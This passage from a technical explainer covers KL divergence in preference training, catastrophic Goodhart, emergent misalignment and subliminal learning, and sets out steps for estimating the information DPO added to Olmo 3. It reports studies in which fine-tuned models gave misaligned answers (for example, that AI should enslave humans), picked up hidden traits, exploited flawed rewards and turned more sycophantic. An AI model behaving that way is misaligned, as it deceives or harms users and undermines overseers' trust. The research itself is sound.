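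For example, suppose a response from the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for every $t$ above 1. The average score is then 1.5. One response in a billion scores above 1,000, and such responses average 1,500. If training makes them occur once in a thousand times, the average score doubles to about 3, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If training instead makes responses that score above a million occur once in a million times, the average rises by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.013 nats could raise the average by at most 0.14.

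In general, giving a total probability of $c/t$ to rewards above $t$ raises the average by at least about $c$. If $\bar F(t)$ is the reference model's probability of exceeding $t$, the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

The logarithm grows more slowly than $t$ for a heavy tail, so the divergence required shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases. But for an exponential tail the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the divergence required does not approach zero.

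If the enormous scores are reward model errors, the responses may be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic" to mean that optimisation brings no real benefit. In the example, 999 responses in 1,000 are as good as before, and the theorem does not establish whether the remaining one is harmful.

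The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They can't exist if the reward has a fixed maximum. More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other.

The doubtful assumption is that the reward model's errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the reward model makes errors with standard deviation 2, but only on responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Almost all of the very highest scores still go to responses in this middle range, so selecting for even higher scores can't raise average quality much past 1. Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give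 the limit as 0, but within the range, better responses are more likely to get very high scores. They suspect that a similar dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

Experiments on two open reward models tested whether real rewards have heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 texts written by Llama-2-7B-chat were approximately normal, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A separate search looked for texts with unusually high scores. If 1% of responses used the best text found, the divergence would be 13.4 nats and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The experiments therefore found no way to get very large rewards with a small divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

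### Narrow training with broad effects

Evidence about untested prompts comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The rate for the more capable GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

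The same training with secure code didn't have this effect, and training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the code.

On the questions where it appears, this change isn't small in KL terms. If GPT-4o would originally have given a misaligned answer once in 10,000 attempts, raising that rate to 20% requires a divergence of at least 1.3 nats per answer. Surprisingly, training on coding prompts could cause this much divergence on other prompts, which a check limited to coding prompts would not have measured.

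Very small adapters are enough to make a model give misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe earlier work by Soligo and colleagues that used rank-1 adapters on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Drake and Eberstadt also compared adapters of different ranks on the 32-billion-parameter version, using the insecure-code data. The model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with a rank-1 adapter, 7.4% with rank 8, 5.1% with rank 32 and 1.3% with rank 64. In separate runs, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

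Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing internal direction that corresponds to a misaligned persona. They suggest that a model with more trainable weights can learn the skill separately. The rank comparison used one run per rank, and the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so rank may not be the only cause. Smaller models in the same family showed no peak in misalignment at low rank. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that misalignment instead increased with rank in a model that handles images as well as text.

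The size of the internal change didn't predict the amount of misalignment either. Full fine-tuning moved the Qwen model's internal states 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did, but not in the misaligned direction. The fine-tuning data also mattered. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned.

Other follow-ups measured changes in loss or in the probabilities of particular answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that misalignment usually rises as the training loss falls, roughly logarithmically. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies three models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, that gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. On fixed pairs of answers, the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer rose relative to the aligned one by 0.29 to 0.47 nats on average. If 0.47 nats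 is the total for a whole answer, the odds increased by 60%, but if it is an average per token, the change would add up to 47 nats over 100 tokens. Either way, it isn't a KL divergence, since the answers weren't fresh samples from the fine-tuned models.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In emergent misalignment, the training answers are visibly bad, but in *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data that appear unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, which requires a divergence of at least 0.65 nats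 per answer.

Misalignment spread the same way. When the teacher model had been trained on insecure code, students trained on the numbers it generated gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on its correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

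The effect required the teacher and student to start from the same or closely matched models, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\delta_T$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, it changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one small step to match those outputs, using squared error, changes its own weights by $\delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\,\delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The two changes then satisfy

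$$\delta_S \cdot \delta_T = \eta\,\|J\delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore can't move against the teacher's change, and normally moves partly along it, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it covers only small steps and doesn't determine how much of a trait will transfer.

The transfer can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A student that had learned a preference for wolves named them 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with an empty one, close to the 9% before training. Measuring KL without the system prompt would have missed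 most of the change.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student without any text from the teacher. The student models wrote their own responses to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probabilities it assigned to the students' tokens. The students still became misaligned, more so than with SFT on the teacher's responses.

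### When divergence does predict damage

Other experiments suggest that divergence on the new task helps predict effects elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and measured how much its performance fell on unrelated tests. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT. Across both methods, divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

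In a toy experiment, a small network learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as the label for an even one. The researchers then tested whether it could still recognise clothing. Divergence explained 96% of the forgetting, the figure Lambert quotes, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. SFT on the correct labels that required the least divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports the researchers' view that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it reweights responses the model already gives, and so tends to find a solution close to the starting point.

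*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a weaker relationship. It reports a correlation of 0.52 between the same divergence and forgetting, which means the divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. It also finds that a larger divergence doesn't always mean more forgetting.

These studies also use the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual training penalty. They average over the original model's responses, so the divergence is large when the new policy has become unlikely to do what the original model did. This makes it a good measure of forgetting, but it detects new behaviour poorly. If a policy does something in 1% of its responses that the original model never did, this divergence may be only 0.01 nats, while the divergence in the usual direction is infinite.

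A stronger KL penalty can still limit unintended changes. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained models on mathematics and programming, then tested safety, truthfulness, sycophancy and a dozen other traits. With plain SFT, scores for two of the models rose or fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points. With the strongest KL penalty they tried, the average change was 2.3 points. The penalty reversed some improvements as well as some damage, because it pulls the policy towards the reference model even where the reference model was worse.

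A change in style alone can also produce a large divergence. Suppose a model used to end one response in 1,000 with "Hope this helps!" and now always does. The divergence is 6.9 nats, about 80 times the divergence from raising the rate of a dangerous answer from one in a million to 1%. In the teacher experiment, the switch from double to single spacing also used part of the budget, though a reader would hardly care.

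### Does preference training have the same effects?

Most studies of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning use SFT. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) predicts misalignment from how closely a prompt's internal representation resembles those of the training data, and leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

The closest evidence for preference training is Blank and colleagues' experiment, in which DPO on apparently neutral comparisons made a model more or less likely to abandon correct answers. The result resembles subliminal learning, but the trained model didn't share its starting weights with the models that wrote the responses, so the calculation above doesn't explain it. The contrast between the models that wrote the responses does explain it.

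Results on forgetting suggest that DPO may behave more like SFT than like reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers to science questions. It forgot about as much as SFT did. A method that sampled the model's own responses and trained only on the correct ones behaved like GRPO. The difference depended on whether the responses came from the current policy, not on whether training also used bad examples. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own outputs might therefore reduce the side effects of preference training, but a SimPO result on one task isn't enough to establish that.

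DPO can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this *likelihood displacement* and links it to an unintended loss of alignment.

In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had smaller side effects than SFT, moving alignment scores by an average of 1.5 points across four models, compared with 5.0 for SFT. But those rewards were reliable. Betley and colleagues cite other researchers who found that learning to exploit flawed rewards can cause emergent misalignment. A reward model trained on human comparisons has more flaws to exploit than a program that checks sums.

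A direct test could use comparisons in which insecure code is preferred to secure code, and a matching control with the labels reversed. Researchers would measure the divergence on coding prompts and on unrelated questions, for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. If the divergence were small on coding prompts but large on unrelated questions, preference training would have the same problem.

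### A change in behaviour or a change in values?

A change in behaviour is a change in what a model does in some set of situations. Calling it a change in values is a stronger claim, because it means that a stable preference for some outcomes now explains the model's choices, including in situations unlike its training. KL divergence can't be used to tell the two apart, because it depends only on the probabilities of responses, not on what produces them.

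Suppose a model trained on reckless financial advice starts recommending dangerous sports. It may now favour risk in general, or it may aim to harm its users. Both explanations predict the same answers about sports, but they predict different answers to someone who is afraid to take a safe drug they need. A model that favours risk would encourage the person to take the drug, while one that aims to harm would make them more afraid. A convincing test would require stating such predictions in advance and checking them across many topics and formats.

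Some evidence suggests that the change goes deeper than copied wording. Training on insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the user in the training data hadn't asked for insecure code, although the code was the same in both cases. Drake and Eberstadt also found a partly shared internal cause. When they added the misaligned direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, 2.8% of the second model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful advice reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But the direction doesn't control bad values in a simple way, since steering away from it during training on bad medical advice raised the rate from about 19% to 28%.

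Other evidence suggests that the models learned shallower habits. Betley and colleagues saw more misalignment when they asked for answers in a format like that of the training data. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. A single new set of values would be more likely to produce a similar pattern each time.

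Askin and colleagues could also reverse the change with good examples from almost any task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length explained most of the apparent, almost immediate return to alignment after a few good examples. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An effect that depends on response length is weak evidence of a real change in values, though easy reversal wouldn't rule one out.

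A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to win their approval will often choose the same response, and annotators will reward both. Preference labels can distinguish the two goals only through comparisons where the more helpful answer is the less pleasing one and annotators recognise that it helps more. Without such comparisons, the labels contain no information about which goal the model should have, however many nats of divergence training produces.

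## How would one estimate the bits for a real preference-tuned model?

An estimate for a real model needs its checkpoints from just before and just after preference training, and the comparisons used in that training. All of these are public for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. According to its developers' report, *Olmo 3*, the DPO stage made one pass through 259,922 comparisons in batches of 128, with $\beta = 5$ and a peak learning rate of one millionth. During this stage the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.8% to 43.3%, and its accuracy on MATH from 65.1% to 79.6%.

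The reference model has to be the SFT checkpoint. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct model's SFT began from a reasoning model that had already gone through SFT, so measuring from the pretrained model would count two rounds of imitation as preference training. The endpoint has to be the DPO checkpoint rather than the final Instruct model, because reinforcement learning followed DPO.

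Tülu 3 would work too. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes DPO on 271,409 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model. But results from one model might not carry over to another. Blank and colleagues found that Tülu 3's own DPO stage slightly reduced sycophantic agreement, while training the same SFT checkpoint on Olmo 3's comparisons more than doubled it.

### Step 1: bound the label information

A set of 259,922 binary labels can carry at most 259,922 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. How far the true figure falls below this limit depends mostly on what the labels are supposed to be about.

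In about 125,000 pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Another 10,000 pairs come from multi-turn conversations, and their preferred responses also came from the stronger of two models. No person chose between the responses. All 135,000 labels follow from one decision by the developers, so together they carry at most about 1 bit about what the developers wanted.

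GPT-4.1 judged the other 125,000 pairs. Its labels can supply up to 125,000 bits about what GPT-4.1 prefers, but how much they supply about what people prefer depends on how often people would agree with them. If people would agree with 75% of the labels, each label carries 0.19 bits about people's preferences, for a total of about 24,000, and less if the labels repeat one another. Repetition seems likely, because when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 comparisons that appeared to cause sycophancy, the trained model's sycophancy hardly changed.

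GPT-4.1's judgements also affected which responses appear in the data. It rated four responses to each prompt, and the developers kept the best and the worst. There are 12 ways to choose a best and a worst from four, so its ratings could supply up to 3.6 bits per prompt. The label accounts for at most 1 of those bits, so a limit based on labels alone leaves out the information in which two responses were kept.

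### Step 2: replay the training

Calculating the absorbed information requires a training log, so one has to rerun DPO from the SFT checkpoint. This is practical, since the DPO stage for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took only 10 hours on eight H100 processors. Blank and colleagues have retrained Olmo 3 on parts of its preference data, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for a controlled study of OLMo 2 that included DPO on 371,767 pairs.

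The replay needs comparisons that the model never trains on. The released DPO checkpoint may have been trained on any of the public comparisons, so its loss on them is not a fair test. One could set aside 10,000 comparisons, keeping all those with the same prompt on the same side of the split, and train on the remaining 250,000. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a smaller run of this kind on OLMo 2, with 24,000 comparisons for training and 2,400 held out.

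Olmo 3 uses a length-normalised version of DPO, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\right).$$

This is still a probability for the label, so the loss is a code length that starts at 1 bit. Standard DPO adds up the log ratios without dividing by response length. For a 500-token response, $\beta = 5$ in the normalised version has the same effect as $\beta = 0.01$ in the standard one, so running the standard version with $\beta = 5$ would be a serious mistake.

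The run makes only one pass through the data, so the estimate can use the whole training log. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 1.00 to 0.60 bits over the first 40,000 pairs and then stays there, matching the held-out loss. Over those 40,000 pairs, the loss averages 0.2 bits above its final value, so the model absorbs 40,000 × 0.2 = 8,000 bits. With 10,000 held-out pairs, the error in the final loss would shift this total by about 1,500 bits.

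The learning rate affects this result the most. Olmo 3's learning rate rises over the first tenth of training, or about 26,000 pairs, and the loss falls slowly while the rate is low. If a faster rise brought the loss down over 27,000 pairs instead of 40,000, the absorbed information would be 5,400 bits, even if the final policy were the same. One should therefore keep the original schedule, repeat the run with several random seeds, and check that the replayed model reaches a win rate near 43.3%.

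A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better model. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on Olmo 3's comparisons with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. Across sizes, the rank correlation between low validation loss and good overall benchmark results was only 0.14. For the smallest model, the settings with the lowest loss gave the worst results on chat benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings would beat the worst in about 84.5% of direct comparisons, and the worst settings left it worse than its SFT checkpoint. The same labels can therefore produce very different models, and the amount of information each absorbed doesn't show which is better.

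### Step 3: shorten the description

Next, one would look for the shortest program that turns the SFT checkpoint into a model with a given win rate. One would train LoRA adapters on the same comparisons at ranks such as 64, 16, 4 and 1, then store each at 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits per weight. At 1 bit per weight, a rank-1 adapter on a model of this size takes about 3 million bits. Adapters that share a few trained numbers across all layers can be smaller still, at a few hundred bits plus the code to apply them.

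Vergara-Browne and colleagues drew such curves for Olmo 3, starting from either the pretrained model or the fully post-trained one and measuring performance on specific tasks. The estimate here starts from the SFT checkpoint instead and uses the win rate as the score.

The description length depends most on the target. DPO raised the win rate by 21.5 points to 43.3%, so recovering half of the gain requires a win rate of 32.6%, and recovering 90% requires 41.2%. The 90% target may need a far longer program. It is also hard to verify, because with 800 test prompts the standard error near 43% is about 1.7 points, almost as large as the gap between 41.2% and 43.3%. Reporting the whole curve of description length against win rate avoids having to choose a single target.

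The program could also include comparisons instead of an adapter. In the Olmo 3 developers' experiments, AlpacaEval scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the program wouldn't need the full dataset. But most of its length would still be text. It could be much shorter if it could call Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B to regenerate the responses, but the description length would then be relative to three models instead of one.

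A win rate measured on a model as small as 0.6 billion parameters may mean little, although using one would save computation. Mahadik and colleagues had two language models judge the same responses. The judges ranked the training settings similarly for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of at least 0.90, but for the 0.6-billion-parameter model the correlation was −0.27.

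### Step 4: estimate the divergence per response

This step can be done with just the two released checkpoints, by sampling responses to held-out prompts from the DPO model and computing the log ratio of the two checkpoints' probabilities for each response.

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies this procedure to a model before and after distillation, using 1.84 million response tokens. The log ratios had a long tail, so a small share of tokens can strongly affect the average. Tokens sampled from the trained model had a tail of positive log ratios, while the log ratios of tokens from the original model tended to be negative. The average over the original model's responses estimates the negative of the divergence in the opposite direction, so mixing the two sets would cancel part of the result.

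The responses must be sampled from the policy at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded. The Olmo 3 developers ran their benchmarks at temperature 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Those settings make unlikely tokens rarer, so saved benchmark responses would give the wrong divergence.

If responses average 500 tokens and the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token, the total is 25 nats, or 36 bits, per response. At the same rate, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would diverge by 721 bits. Response length can change the answer more than anything else in this step, so the estimate should state the average length and any cut-off. Length is also why the Instruct model is a more convenient example than Olmo 3's reasoning model, which can write up to 32,000 tokens.

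Comparing the SFT checkpoint with itself should give exactly zero. If it doesn't, the software is adding noise. Tülu 3, for example, turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so that repeated calculations in reinforcement learning would give the same token probabilities.

The released checkpoint is also one of many that the same recipe could have produced. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares two ways of training models on checkable tasks, one divergence from the original model averaged 2.54 over three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.39. Other reported values varied much less. Sampling more responses wouldn't reduce this variation, but repeating the training with several seeds would show how large it is for DPO.

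### Step 5: split the divergence

Each log ratio from the previous step belongs to a token position, so one can add them up separately for the first 10 tokens, the next 90 and so on. *Shallow Preference Signals* reports that the divergence between a DPO model and its reference was high in the first tokens and then fell.

The way finished responses are counted can change the average divergence at each position. Suppose only a tenth of responses reach position 800, and those diverge there by 0.04 nats. The average over responses still running is 0.04 nats, but the average over all responses is 0.004, with finished responses counted as zero. Summing across positions gives the correct total only when each average includes all responses.

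Olmo 3's data can also be divided by prompt type, including chat, mathematics, programming, science and safety. The average divergence depends heavily on the mix of types, so a table by type is more useful than a single average. For example, about 10% of the comparisons use safety prompts. If the divergence were 10 bits on those and 39 bits on all others, the average would be 36 bits over the training mix but 24.5 bits over a test set with half safety prompts.

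The test should include situations that are rare in the data, such as a user objecting to a correct answer. Blank and colleagues measured a rise in sycophantic agreement from 12% to 32%. In otherwise identical conversations, that rise requires a divergence of at least 0.20 bits in the second answer. A difference in style could easily produce a hundred times as much, so one should also measure such behaviours directly.

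### Controls

A shuffled-label control replaces every label, including the held-out ones, with a coin toss. The absorbed information should be close to zero, or below it if the model becomes overconfident, and the win rate should not rise. The divergence may still be well above zero, because training on noise also moves the policy. The control therefore shows how much divergence the training procedure produces when there is nothing to learn. Olmo 3 reports a similar control for reinforcement learning, in which the pretrained model received random rewards and no benchmark improved.

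Reversing every label is a useful companion test. A reversed rule is about as easy to learn as the original, so the model should absorb a similar amount of information while its behaviour moves in the opposite direction. Sycophancy did move in the opposite direction when Blank and colleagues reversed labels.

*Labels that reward only length.* These labels mark the longer response in each pair as preferred. The policy should learn this rule from few labels, and its responses should get longer. If the raw win rate rises but the gain disappears after controlling for length, the real labels could also have produced that gain through length alone. The result will depend on the type of prompt, because the developers limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs.

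*Duplicated comparisons.* Including every pair twice doubles the number of labels but adds no label information. The usual formula for absorbed information no longer works, because the second copy of a label is not a new sample. If the model encodes second copies at 0.55 bits each because it partly remembers them, while new labels still take 0.60, the 250,000 copies would subtract 12,500 bits and turn the earlier 8,000 into −4,500. The correct calculation counts only the first copy of each pair. The divergence may grow, since the model takes twice as many steps.

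A related experiment in *Tulu 3* started with 64,000 prompts, each with four responses, and increased the number of pairs to 383,000 by recombining the responses. Average performance stayed about the same, with slight declines on some benchmarks. Four responses form six pairs but have only 24 possible orders, so six labels based on one ranking carry at most 4.6 bits. The limit for the larger dataset is therefore about 293,000 bits instead of 383,000.

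One could compare some responses from the two checkpoints, describe the differences in a paragraph, and give that paragraph to the SFT model as a system prompt. The writer must not see the test prompts. If the prompted model reaches the target win rate, the paragraph is a short description of what DPO did, at least by that measure. One should also measure the divergence of the DPO model from the prompted SFT model. If a prompt of 900 characters, or 7,200 bits, reduced this divergence from 36 to 24 bits per response, it would save 12 bits per response, a third of the original divergence, and would make up for its own length after 600 responses. The prompted model should also be tested on MATH, because a style prompt may raise the win rate without reproducing the 14.5-point gain in mathematics.

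### The estimates side by side

The table combines published figures with the invented ones from the steps above. The invented figures illustrate the calculation and are not predictions for Olmo 3.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on label information | 259,922 bits | Published number of comparisons |
| Information in GPT-4.1's labels about what people prefer | at most 24,000 bits | **Illustrative**, assumes 75% accuracy |
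| Absorbed label information | 8,000 bits | **Illustrative** loss curve |
| Description length, written prompt | 7,200 bits | **Illustrative**, if the prompt reaches the target |
| Description length, rank-1 adapter at 1 bit per weight | 3 million bits | **Illustrative**, if the adapter reaches the target |
| Size of all the weights | 112 billion bits | Calculated for 7 billion 16-bit weights |
| Divergence per response | 36 bits | **Illustrative** |
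| Divergence over a million responses | 36 million bits | **Illustrative** |
| Least divergence needed for the rise in sycophancy | 0.20 bits per answer | Calculated from published rates |

The values range from less than a bit to more than 100 billion because they measure different quantities. As in the politeness example, the total divergence grows with every response, while the label information and the description length do not.

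If the prompt and the adapter reached the same win rate, the true description length would be at most 7,200 bits, and most of the adapter's 3 million bits would be unnecessary. The absorbed information could be larger or smaller, because it also depends on how quickly the model learned.

Some combinations of results would indicate a mistake. For example, the absorbed label information shouldn't exceed 259,922 bits unless training was so unstable that the model predicted labels worse than chance.

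### Common errors

Training software usually reports losses in nats. Using nats throughout makes every result about 31% smaller than in bits, which hardly matters when the rows differ by factors of thousands. Mixing the units within one subtraction causes a much larger error. In the replay example, the labels take 158,000 bits to encode during training, and the final policy would need 150,000 bits for the same number of new labels. Forgetting to convert the held-out loss would make the second number 104,000, and the absorbed information would appear to be 54,000 bits instead of 8,000.

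The number of trained parameters doesn't measure information either, because full fine-tuning can change all 112 billion bits of Olmo 3's weights whether the labels are real or shuffled.

Treating reinforcement learning episodes as independent also inflates the count. Olmo 3 Instruct's later reinforcement learning stage ran for 450 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt. At 1 bit per response, that would be 230,400 bits. But if every prompt had a single correct answer, each group of eight responses could supply at most 3.2 bits, and the total would be about 91,000. Some of the rewards were scores from a language model, which need a separate calculation.

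Estimates of the KL divergence become noisy when responses are long. If the summed log ratio has a standard deviation of 20 nats, 1,000 responses give a standard error of 0.6 nats, or 0.9 bits. That is accurate enough to measure a total of 36 bits, but detecting a change of 0.2 bits within that total would take about 160,000 responses. Several responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the standard error should be based on the variation between prompts.

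Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary reduces this noise more safely than discarding extreme log ratios, which can remove the few tokens where the two models differ most.
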